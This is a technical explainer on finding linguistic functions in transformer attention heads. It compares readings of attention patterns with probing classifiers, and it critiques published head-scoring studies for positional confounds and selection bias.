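# Finding linguistic functions in transformer attention heads: attention patterns compared with probing classifiers

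## What an attention head does and what it means to find a linguistic function in one

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, roughly one per word, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information between positions. Much of grammar consists of links between words, some of them far apart, such as the link between a verb and its object or between a pronoun and the name it stands for. Since about 2018, researchers have therefore searched for heads that specialise in particular links.

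Researchers look for linguistic functions in attention heads in two main ways. Some examine a head's attention pattern, the table of weights that gives how much each position draws from every other position. Others train a probe, a small supervised classifier that predicts a linguistic property from the model's frozen internal values. Either method can lead to a claim like "this attention head does direct objects". Understanding what such a claim could mean requires knowing what an attention head computes.

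### The computation inside one attention head

Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_h o_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$$

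Here $o_i^{\ell,h}$ is the head output of attention head $h$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which works on each position separately after the attention heads have made their additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the equation: the residual stream at any layer equals the vector the model started with for that word plus everything that earlier components have added. This is why it makes sense to speak of the contribution of a single attention head at all. (Models also rescale each vector before a layer reads it, a step these formulas leave out.)

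An attention head has four learned matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, turn the residual stream into a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ at the position that receives information and a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ at each position that might supply it. The match between query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{t} \exp(s_{it})}$$

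The number $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, while the residual stream has from several hundred to tens of thousands of coordinates. The weights $a_{ij}$, which make up the attention pattern, are positive and sum to one for every receiving position, so an attention head always attends to something, even in a sentence that does not contain the relation a researcher is looking for.

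The other two matrices determine what travels. In the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt, the head output is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the residual stream at position $j$ to $d_h$ numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to full size. How much position $j$ contributes therefore depends on both the attention weight and the size of the transformed vector $x_j W_V W_O$, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, define a head's output slightly differently, as the weighted sum of the value vectors before $W_O$ is applied. The choice of definition makes little difference to a linear probe, since $W_O$ normally loses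 no information.

Queries and keys determine where an attention head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this split with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the second run computes a linear function of the input words.

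The split also limits what one attention head can do. Once the attention weight is fixed, the vector that a word contributes does not depend on which word is attending to it. Elhage and colleagues found an effect of this limit in small one-layer models. If a single head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and so raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

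*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) states that anyone can plot an attention map and read it, whereas the value half of a head is a dense vector whose coordinates have no reason to match anything a person can name. Researchers can therefore read the attention pattern directly, but they usually need a probe to interpret the head's output.

The positions a head can attend to depend on the type of model. An encoder such as BERT learns by filling in masked words, and each position can attend both left and right. A decoder such as GPT or Pythia (a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training) learns by predicting the next word, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A decoder's head can therefore link two grammatically related words only from the later word to the earlier one. In "The cat chased the mouse", it can attend from the object "mouse" to the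 verb "chased" and from "chased" to the subject "cat", but not from "cat" to "chased".

### One sentence through one attention head

This example uses invented numbers to follow a single attention head at the position of "mouse" in that sentence. The queries and keys have four coordinates, so each match is divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. For the transformed vectors, the table shows only two coordinates of the residual stream. We assume that the first is large for past-tense verbs and the second for animals.

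| Word attended to | Query · key | Score | Weight | Transformed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | (0, 0) |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0.099 | (0, 2) |
| chased | 6 | 3 | 0.730 | (3, 0) |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | (0, 0) |
| mouse | 2 | 1 | 0.099 | (0, 2) |

Softmax exponentiates the five scores, giving 1, 2.72, 20.09, 1 and 2.72, then divides each result by their sum, about 27.5, to get the weights. A score three times as high as that of "cat" becomes a weight more than seven times as high. Multiplying each transformed vector by its weight and adding the results gives a head output of (2.19, 0.40). The model adds this output to the residual stream at "mouse", which now contains a strong signal of a past-tense verb and a weak signal of animals.

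If we change only the value and output matrices, so that "chased" has the transformed vector (0, 0), the attention pattern stays the same, with 0.730 of the weight on the verb. But the output becomes (0, 0.40), and nothing about the verb reaches "mouse". A researcher who looked only at the attention weights could not tell the two cases apart.

### Linguistic labels, treebanks and scores

To claim that an attention head links objects to verbs, we need an independent record of which words are the objects of which verbs. Linguists' labels provide this record. The simplest label is the part of speech, which applies to a single word. For example, "cat" is a noun, "chased" is a verb, and "the" is a determiner.

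A dependency relation links one word, the dependent, to another, its governor. In a dependency tree, as usually defined, one word, the root, has no governor, and every other word has exactly one (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In the example, "chased" is the root. It governs "cat" as its subject (labeled *nsubj*) and "mouse" as its object (*obj*, or *dobj* in an older scheme), and each noun governs its determiner (*det*). A governor can have many dependents, but the question "which word governs this one?" has a single right answer for every word except the root.

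Agreement requires one word's form to match another's. English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the cat chases" and "the cats chase". A verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer. In "the cats near the dog chase the mouse", the plural verb "chase" agrees with "cats" rather than "dog". Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the mouse" and "it" in "the cat chased the mouse until it hid". Unlike dependency relations, coreference links can cross sentence boundaries.

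A treebank is a collection of sentences with such trees attached. Human annotators either draw the trees or correct those produced by a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences. But according to Jurafsky and Martin, some of the most widely used English treebanks were converted automatically from older ones that grouped words into phrases. Universal Dependencies, an open project with more than 600 contributors, maintains a common annotation scheme across languages. Its release 2.17 contained 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*), and release 2.18, from May 2026, contains about 2.3 million sentences (Universal Dependencies, 2026).

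Treebanks record conventions as well as facts. In "flight to Houston", Universal Dependencies makes "Houston" the governor of "to", while the Stanford scheme that Clark and colleagues used makes "to" the governor of "Houston". An attention head in which nouns attend to their prepositions is therefore attending to governors under the Stanford scheme, but the same head is attending to dependents under Universal Dependencies.

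Two scores measure how closely a proposed tree matches the one in the treebank. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the right governor. The undirected version (UUAS) is the share of the treebank tree's links that also appear in the proposed tree, ignoring direction. The two scores can differ sharply, so a UUAS from one study is not comparable with a UAS from another. Suppose a method makes "cat" the root of the example sentence and places "chased" under it, with everything else correct. All four links are present, so the UUAS is 100%. But "cat" and "chased" both have the wrong governor (the treebank has "cat" under "chased", and "chased" as the root), so the UAS is three out of five, or 60%.

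These scores concern a model's internal values. The standard test of whether a model's behaviour follows the grammar uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, usually one acceptable and one not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model is correct on a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Programs generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote, which keeps length and vocabulary nearly constant within a pair. A majority of human raters agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time. The method requires no trained classifier, which Warstadt and colleagues regard as its main advantage over supervised tests, where it is hard to separate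 what the model already encoded from what the classifier learned.

GPT-2, the strongest model in that 2019 comparison, chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs, against 88.6% for individual people. The gap was smaller on subject-verb agreement, at 89.0% against 90.9%. Agreement has since become easy for models. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extended such tests to 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages, built from Universal Dependencies treebanks, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites an average of 95.8% on its European languages for models with just 125 million parameters. Agreement pairs now distinguish poorly between strong models, but they are more useful for studying a model's internals, because damage to a part the model needs will clearly lower a near-perfect score. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses BLiMP and related benchmarks to locate the units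 that respond to agreement in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

### Three claims about one attention head

With this vocabulary in place, "this attention head does direct objects" turns out to be ambiguous between three claims that writers often run together.

Finding a linguistic function in an attention head may mean that the head attends along a grammatical relation. For example, when the current word is an object, the head gives the largest weight to that object's verb. Clark and colleagues reported this pattern for the tenth attention head in BERT's eighth layer. The claim is only about the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Researchers test it by comparing the head's choices with the relations marked in a treebank, and the head's score with a positional baseline, which is the score of a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance.

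Finding a linguistic function in a head may mean that the head's output carries a property, for instance that a probe can predict from $o_i$ whether the word at position $i$ is an object. A property is called present if it can be predicted from the model's internal values. Barez and colleagues warn that information can be present as a leftover from earlier processing, without any later part of the model using it.

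Or it may mean that the model's behaviour depends on the attention head carrying the property. Testing this requires an intervention. One can remove the head's contribution (ablation), for instance by setting its output to zero, and count how many more minimal pairs the model then gets wrong.

These claims mostly don't imply one another. A model can use information only if it is present, although a weak probe may fail to detect it. Attention along a relation guarantees neither presence nor use. In the altered example, the head put 0.730 of its attention weight on the verb, but its output carried no information about the verb.

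Real models show the same gap. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) studied translation by language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and modified attention heads so that they attended more along a chosen relation. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one head already attended strongly along a relation relevant to inflection, but modifying it made no difference to accuracy. This is weaker evidence than an ablation would be, since more attention may add nothing when a head already attends strongly. Still, it means that strong attention alone is not enough to conclude that a head matters for the result.

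The same study also suggests that one attention head can have several functions. Several attention heads each improved accuracy when modified to attend along quite different relations, in different language pairs and for different grammatical phenomena. An attention head that passes a test for direct objects may also pass tests that nobody ran, so a positive result is better evidence that direct objects are one of the things it handles than that they are its only function.

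Some recent work collects more than one kind of evidence. Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on versions of English with altered function words (determiners, prepositions and the like). They looked for attention heads that specialise in function words, and separately removed function words from the input to measure how far the models rely on them. Models trained on more natural versions showed more of this specialisation and relied more on function words. These results are good evidence that the models rely on function words, but they do not yet show that the models do so through those particular heads, because removing a word from the input removes it from every head at once.

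### A relation between two positions and a property at one

Attention patterns and probes usually measure different things, though they are often presented as a quick way and a thorough way of measuring the same thing. An attention weight $a_{ij}$ concerns a possible link between the words at positions $i$ and $j$. The five-word example has 25 such weights (15 in a decoder). A probe on a head output typically receives a single vector $o_i$ and returns a label for position $i$, such as "noun", "plural" or "object", without giving the position of the verb.

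Probes and attention patterns can give different results because the sum in the formula for $o_i$ erases where each contribution came from. In the example, the first coordinate at "mouse" was 2.19, from a weight of 0.730 on one verb. If the sentence is instead "The cat that hissed chased the mouse" and the weight splits evenly, with 0.365 on "hissed" and 0.365 on "chased", both with the transformed vector (3, 0), the first coordinate is again 2.19. A probe that classifies this value as "attached to a past-tense verb" gives the same answer as before, but the attention pattern no longer picks out the right verb.

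A head's attention pattern can also be accurate when its output is of little use to a probe. In an encoder, "cat" and "mouse" might both put 0.730 of their weight on "chased". Judged by its pattern, this head is excellent, since it finds the correct governor for both nouns. But the verb contributes the same vector to each noun, which doesn't help a probe tell subjects from objects. Any success the probe has must come from the small remaining weights.

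In the extreme case, every position in an attention head attends only to itself. The pattern then contains no links between words, so no treebank relation would match it. A probe may still predict parts of speech almost perfectly from the head's output, because the output at each position comes from that word's own vector, which carries this information. Whether this counts as a linguistic function depends on whether a study is looking for relations between words or properties of words, and researchers should decide which before comparing scores. An attention head that finds the verb for 80% of objects is not comparable to a probe that identifies objects with 80% accuracy, because the head's task is to select one word from the whole sentence, while the probe's is to choose between two labels.

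Clark and colleagues trained a probe that takes the attention weights between two words, in both directions, and predicts whether one governs the other. It is scored by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), so its results can be compared directly with those from reading governors off an attention pattern. But the probe combines the weights of all 144 attention heads in BERT-base, so a good score shows that the patterns together contain a great deal of syntax and doesn't show what any single head contributes.

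## Scoring heads by where they attend

To compare an attention pattern with a treebank, researchers have to turn each row of weights into a choice of one word. Clark and colleagues did this simply, by treating each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base as a classifier that needs no training and predicts, for a given word, whichever other word receives the most weight. Most of the later studies discussed here use this rule or a close variant.

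### From a row of weights to one word

The first step is to run the model on the sentences of a treebank and save every attention pattern. Clark and colleagues used the Wall Street Journal part of the English Penn Treebank, with Stanford dependency labels.

The saved weights link tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in this data into several tokens. Clark and colleagues therefore merged the tokens back into words by adding the weights that go *to* the pieces of a split word and averaging the weights that come *from* them. For example, if "treebank" is split into "tree" and "bank", and another word puts 0.2 of its weight on "tree" and 0.3 on "bank", then that word puts 0.5 on "treebank". The weights from "tree" and the weights from "bank" each form a row that sums to one, so the average of the two rows also sums to one. Adding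 the rows would give the same most-attended word, because the sum is twice the average, but it can change the results of methods that compare weights across rows.

The next step is to drop the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text. These often attract a large part of the weight, so the prediction for a word may rest on a small remainder. Clark and colleagues found that ignoring the markers made little difference to accuracy for most attention heads. The prediction for word $i$ is then

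$$\text{pick}(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i} a_{ij}$$

For a relation $R$, which is a set of pairs of a dependent $d$ and its governor $g$, there are two scores:

$$\text{acc}_{d \to g} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(d,g) \in R} \mathbb{1}[\text{pick}(d) = g], \qquad \text{acc}_{g \to d} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(d,g) \in R} \mathbb{1}[\text{pick}(g) = d]$$

A head can be scored on a grammatical relation in two directions. The first score is the share of dependents that attend most to their governor, and the second is the share of governors that attend most to the dependent. Of the 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list, 13 scored best in the first direction. They suggest this is because a governor may have several dependents but can attend most to only one word. The exception was the object of a preposition, where the preposition attends to its noun.

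Both sums include only words that stand in the relation, so the scores are easy to overinterpret. A high score for direct objects means that, given a direct object, the head usually attends from it to its verb. The head may do the same for subjects.

Scoring needs a small change for decoders, because in a decoder only the later of two words can attend to the earlier one. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) scored GPT-2 and Pythia models by taking the strongest attention link to *or* from each word. This mixes weights on different scales. The tenth word of a text divides its attention among ten positions, so it gives each 0.1 on average. In a window of 1,024 tokens, the words after it divide theirs among many more positions and give each about 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox tried rescaling the weights, got similar results, and reported the results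 without rescaling.

### Building whole trees

Linking each word to the word it attends to most does not always produce a tree. In "The cat chased the mouse", suppose the second "the" gives 0.6 of its attention weight to "mouse" and 0.1 to "chased", while "mouse" gives 0.5 to "the" and 0.3 to "chased". The two words then link to each other in a loop, and neither links to the verb.

To get a complete parse, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used a method that Alessandro Raganato and Jörg Tiedemann had applied to translation models a year earlier. They treated attention weights as links from every word to every other word and used the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm to find the maximum spanning tree, the tree with the largest total weight that reaches every word. With "chased" as the root of the example, the loop between "the" and "mouse"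 must break in one of two places. If "the" stays linked to "mouse" and "mouse" attaches to "chased", the links weigh 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If "mouse" stays linked to "the" and "the" attaches to "chased", they weigh 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The algorithm chooses the first option, which is correct. Because it does so even though "mouse" attended more to its determiner than to its verb, a good tree is partly a result of the algorithm and not only of the attention weights.

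Htut and colleagues also gave the algorithm the correct root from the treebank, which they acknowledge may raise the scores slightly. All the models get this help, but the simple baseline tree used for comparison does not. They then scored the trees by UUAS, which ignores the direction of dependencies.

*More Room for Language* (2024) uses an undirected variant that multiplies each attention weight by the weight in the opposite direction, $a_{ij}\,a_{ji}$, and finds the maximum spanning tree of the products. A product is large only if both words attend to each other. If "mouse" gives 0.73 to "chased" but gets only 0.05 back, the product is below 0.04. The variant cannot work on a decoder, where one of the two weights is always zero.

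There is also a composite score, which Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used on BERT and Aoyama and Wilcox took over for decoders. It finds the best attention head for each relation and averages their accuracies, weighted by how common each relation is:

$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\sum_R |R| \cdot \text{acc}_R(\text{best head for } R)}{\sum_R |R|}$$

Despite its name, this number can't be compared with a parser's UAS. To compute it, you have to know that a word is, say, an object before choosing which attention head to use, and a parser doesn't have that information in advance.

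### What the 144 heads of BERT-base find

Clark and colleagues compared the best attention head for each relation with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best. For direct objects, the baseline picks the word two places to the left of the object, such as "chased" for "mouse" in "chased the mouse". The table shows some of their results as percentages. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much lower the head's error rate is than the baseline's.

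| Relation | Example (dependent in italics) | Best attention head | Positional baseline | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | give *up* | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90 |
| Determiner | *the* mouse | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | chased the *mouse* | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* chased | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Object of preposition | to *Houston* | 76.3 | 34.6 | 64 |
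| Clausal complement | said it *hid* | 48.8 | 12.4 | 42 |
| Subject | the *cat* chased | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Adjective | *small* mouse | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Noun modifier | *stock* market | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |

The results for determiners and direct objects are real gains, since no fixed-distance rule is nearly as accurate. The noun-modifier accuracy of 70.4% is almost no improvement on the 70.2% scored by always picking the next word. Raw differences can also understate a gain. The particle score is only 7.7 points above its baseline, but the largest possible gain was 8.6 points.

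The tenth attention head in layer 4 scores highest of the 144 on noun modifiers, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. The best fixed-distance rule for all four relations is to pick the next word to the right. The passive result shows that this head does more than that, but its scores don't justify naming it after any one of the four relations. "Words attend to the main word of their phrase, somewhere to the right" would describe all of them.

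No single attention head captures the subject relation well, which is surprising because BERT-style models handle subject-verb agreement well, and agreement requires information about the subject to reach the verb. The best head's attention pointed to the verb for only 58.5% of subjects. Scores were no higher for attention from verb to subject, the direction that agreement would seem to need. Several heads may each carry part of the information, or it may reach the verb indirectly.

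Scoring also involves judgement. In "the cat's tail", the Stanford labels make "cat" the dependent of "tail", but in the best head for possessives, the sixth in layer 7, "'s" attends to "tail" instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct and reported 80.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 47.7%. That is reasonable, since which word counts as the dependent is a convention, but a researcher who makes such an allowance after seeing the attention pattern should make it for the baseline too.

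No attention head did well on syntax as a whole. The best head found the governor of 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chose the next word to the right.

For coreference, Clark and colleagues used the CoNLL-2012 dataset, with documents cut to 128 tokens. They counted how often the main word of a mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. The fourth attention head in layer 5 was right 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A rule-based system that checks for matching strings, then matching main words, then matching number, gender and person reached 69%. The attention head came closest to the rule-based system on mentions built around common nouns (58% against 60%), where matching main words reached only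 40%. This suggests that the head does more than detect repeated words, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it may match synonyms.

### Specialists without a generalist

Htut and colleagues ran the same test that year on two larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, each with 384 attention heads. They used an English treebank with Universal Dependencies labels and ignored direction even for single links, so a link counted if either word attended to the other. Their results for BERT still look much like Clark's. The best attention head in the uncased model, which ignores capital letters, found 86.4% of direct objects, against 40.5% for the positional baseline, and 96.3% of determiners, against 56.7%. The advantage for adjectives was again small, at 84.0% against 78.7%.

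In most cases, the spanning trees from BERT and RoBERTa beat the baseline, a right-branching tree that chains each word to the next. The margin was small, even with the correct root supplied. Htut and colleagues concluded that these models have attention heads that specialise in particular relations but none that parses whole sentences. They added that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax that such models are known to learn.

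Their RoBERTa results support that warning. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer on more data, and it does better on a wide range of language tasks. Yet it scored lower under the most-attended-word rule, with 69.3% on direct objects against BERT's 86.4%, and 74.4% on determiners against 96.3%. When Htut and colleagues extracted spanning trees from the same attention patterns, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the four relations they plotted. Since the ranking of two models can depend on the extraction rule, a lower score is poor evidence that a model has learned less grammar.

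### Ruling out position and chance structure

The positional baseline matters because attention heads that attend by position are common. On Wikipedia text, Clark and colleagues found four attention heads in BERT-base that put, on average, more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next. Any of these heads will score well on a relation whose two words are usually adjacent.

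But a fixed-distance baseline is easy to beat. A rule such as "pick the nearest verb to the left" would probably find far more than 40% of English direct objects using only word classes and word order. An attention head that beats the baseline by 47 points therefore does more than count positions, but it may still follow a rule much simpler than a dependency parse.

A stronger test is to change the words' positions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous nouns, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the second attention head of layer 3 looked like an excellent candidate for this role. On average, 0.76 of the noun's attention went to the modifier, which was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for that model. But the modifier came directly before the noun in every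 sentence.

Rivière and Trott first subtracted the attention that each head pays to preceding words in general. The candidate head still attended significantly more to modifiers than to other preceding words. They then inserted a phrase with little meaning between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and the candidate's attention from the noun went mainly to "of". The head had been attending to the preceding word all along, but more strongly in these sentences than in general. The first head in the same layer, which the statistical correction for position had not separated from the candidate, still attended to the modifier after the insertion, as did several heads in the 410-million-parameter model.

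Another check is to apply the whole procedure to a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture but has not been trained. This shows how many links the architecture and scoring method produce on their own. In the study by Htut and colleagues, the best attention heads of a random BERT-large scored between 11% and 22%, depending on the relation, so training accounts for most of what they found in the trained models. The positional baseline scored higher than the random model for 14 of their 15 relations, which makes it the harder test to pass. The exception was adverbial clauses, whose distance from the governing word varies so much that the best fixed distance was right only about 10% of the time.

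### Choosing the best of many heads

Reporting the best attention head out of 144 also introduces a bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Imagine that all 144 attention heads truly find the right word half the time, and a researcher tests them on 100 cases. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best attention head will score around 50 + 2.6 × 5 = 63%. Tested on 100 new cases, it would be expected to fall back to 50%. Scoring each head in both directions, as Clark and colleagues did, doubles the number of candidates to 288 and raises the expected winner to about 64%.

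A simple remedy is to choose the attention head on one part of the data and report its score on another. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Htut and colleagues describe doing this for their single-head results. Htut and colleagues picked the highest-scoring attention head using the same sentences on which they reported its score.

How much this matters depends mostly on the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and a true accuracy of 70%, the same calculation shows that luck inflates the top head's score by only about 1.2 points. That could account for the 0.2-point advantage for noun modifiers, but not for the large gains for determiners or direct objects. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which all the attention heads are equally good and their errors are independent. Heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, which leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky score, and a head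 that is far better than the others would score highest without luck.

A random model goes through the same selection, so its score already includes some luck. Random BERT's highest score, 22.2%, came on clausal subjects, the rarest relation tested.

Those clausal subjects also show how selection can affect a published claim. Htut and colleagues scored two more versions of BERT-large, both fine-tuned (trained further), one to judge whether sentences are acceptable and the other, on MNLI, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Neither changed the overall results much, but they reported that the MNLI version was more than 5 points better on two relations between clauses, and took this as a sign that training on meaning encourages long-distance links. On clausal subjects, such as "railing against trade" in "railing against trade makes sense", the best score rose from 48.1% to 63.0%.

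Every clausal-subject score in the study is a multiple of 1/27. The two just given are 13/27 and 17/27, and the positional baseline of 25.9% is 7/27. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list exactly 27 clausal subjects in the current release of the treebank, with three passive ones under a separate label. The 15-point gain therefore comes from four clauses. The cased version of BERT, without fine-tuning, got 15 right, two fewer than the MNLI version.

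Even in the most favourable case, where the fine-tuned model kept all 13 correct answers and added four, a two-sided sign test gives a 1 in 8 probability of a result this one-sided by chance. The test also doesn't account for choosing the best head, which has a large effect in samples this small. If 384 attention heads each had a true accuracy of 50% on clausal subjects, the best would be expected to get about 21 of the 27 right, or 78%.

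For the other relation, adverbial clauses, the score rose from 26.6% to 34.5%. Universal Dependencies lists 293 of these, which fits the reported scores, so the gain is about 23 clauses. That is roughly twice the standard error of the difference between two independent samples, and would be modest evidence for an effect of fine-tuning if Htut and colleagues had fixed the attention heads beforehand. Since they chose the best head separately for each model on the test sentences, the effect is plausible but still needs testing on new data.

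### Recent uses of the method

Researchers have since used attention scores to follow models through training. Chen and colleagues trained BERT models from scratch and computed the composite UAS at regular intervals on 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents. The score rose abruptly, and accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to climb steeply soon afterwards. Aoyama and Wilcox found the same order in Pythia, where the attention score jumped after about 512 million tokens. But when Chen and colleagues compared finished models that differed only in their random starting weights, those with higher attention scores were not better at grammar. The score seems more reliable for telling whether a model has reached this stage of training than for comparing models that have passed it.

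Yang and colleagues, whose GPT-2 models learned from altered versions of English, adapted the method of Aoyama and Wilcox in 2026 to study function words. For each pair of words they took the larger of the two attention weights, found each word's strongest partner, and computed the share of words whose partner was a function word:

$$S_F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{pick}(i) \in F]$$

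Here $F$ is the set of function words and $N$ is the number of words tested. The target is looser than in the earlier studies because any function word counts, even one with no grammatical link to word $i$. For each BLiMP category, Yang and colleagues recorded which attention head had the highest score. They then measured how widely these top-scoring heads were spread over the model's 144 attention heads.

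In models trained on natural English, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, scored highest in most of the categories. The average entropy of the top-scoring heads was 2.74 bits, equivalent to about seven heads coming top equally often. In models trained on text with function words moved away from phrase boundaries, it was 4.02 bits, equivalent to about sixteen heads. This comparison is hard to interpret without a positional baseline, because moving function words also changes what a purely positional attention head would score. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by shuffling which function word appeared where while keeping the positions fixed, and the entropy still rose to 3.64 bits.

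Yang and colleagues call the concentrated pattern stable across their three random seeds, but the natural-English runs gave 2.47, 2.05 and 3.71 bits, a wider spread than in four of the five other conditions. With the third seed, the winners were more concentrated in three of the altered languages than in natural English. More training runs would be needed to establish a difference between natural English and the altered languages.

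*Syntactic Analysis in Transformers through Attention Heads* (2025) illustrates the risk of omitting a positional baseline. In it, Oliveira, Claro and Cavalcante examined BERTimbau, a BERT model trained on Brazilian Portuguese, using 42 sentences they wrote with a linguist's help. They kept the set small to save computing, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the results generalise. They measured the attention weight from each subject to its verb in each of the model's 144 heads, and concluded that the third head of layer 2 tracks subjects and verbs across constructions.

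Their figures largely fit a simpler explanation, which is that the attention head always attends to the next word. In 9 of the 13 example sentences they print, the verb comes directly after the subject noun, as in "Maria convidou os amigos" ("Maria invited the friends"). The head gave the verb more than 0.99 of the subject's attention weight in several constructions whose printed examples all have this order. It dropped out of the top three for passives, where an auxiliary comes between the two words, and for unusual word orders such as "Chegou João" ("John arrived"), where the verb comes first.

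The spanning trees support the same conclusion. Oliveira and colleagues report a UUAS of 0.4579 for this attention head and for two others, in layers 3 and 6. The same three heads also score 0.4579 in multilingual BERT. Heads with different grammatical functions are very unlikely to have the same score to four decimal places in two models. Heads that attend to the next word or the previous word would have identical scores, because both produce a tree that chains neighbouring words together and UUAS ignores direction. For "The cat chased the mouse", such a chain recovers three of the four links. If this is what happened, 0.4579 is the score of a positional baseline, and these attention heads do not improve on it.

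Oliveira and colleagues made this harder to notice by ranking heads on UUAS minus 0.2 times the entropy of their attention weights. This favours heads that put nearly all their weight on one word, as positional heads do. The ninth attention head of layer 6 had the highest UUAS in their tables for both models, 0.5439 in BERTimbau and 0.5803 in multilingual BERT, but the penalty dropped it to eighth and fifth place respectively. It is the better candidate for a head that follows syntax. Its lead is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in both models, although both scores come from the same 42 sentences.

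## What attention weights leave out

Anyone who scores an attention pattern against a treebank assumes that the word with the largest weight affects the head's output most. The pattern alone is not enough to confirm this, because the output also depends on the vectors that the weights multiply.

### Weight and contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues turned the hidden half of the computation into a measurement. Let $f(x_j)$ be the transformed vector at position $j$, including a constant $b_V$ that BERT adds to every value vector. Then

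$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

The head output $o_i$ is the sum of the terms $a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$, and the length of a term (its norm) measures how much that position contributes. Since attention weights are positive, this is simply the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

$$\| a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \| = a_{ij}\, \| f(x_j) \|$$

The following invented example describes an attention head at the word "mouse". The separator is a marker that follows each passage in BERT's input.

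| Attended to | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| chased | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| cat | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The separator has more than five times the weight of "chased" but contributes less. Vector lengths in BERT differ enough for this to happen. In the fourth attention head of layer 2, the longest transformed vector was about thirteen times as long as the shortest. Most heads vary much less, with a standard deviation that averages 22% of the mean, so correcting for vector length matters between two ordinary words mainly when their weights are fairly close. For example, a word with a weight of 0.50 and a vector 22% shorter than average (0.50 × 0.78 = 0.39) contributes slightly less than a word with a weight of 0.35 and a vector 22% longer than average (0.35 × 1.22 = 0.43).

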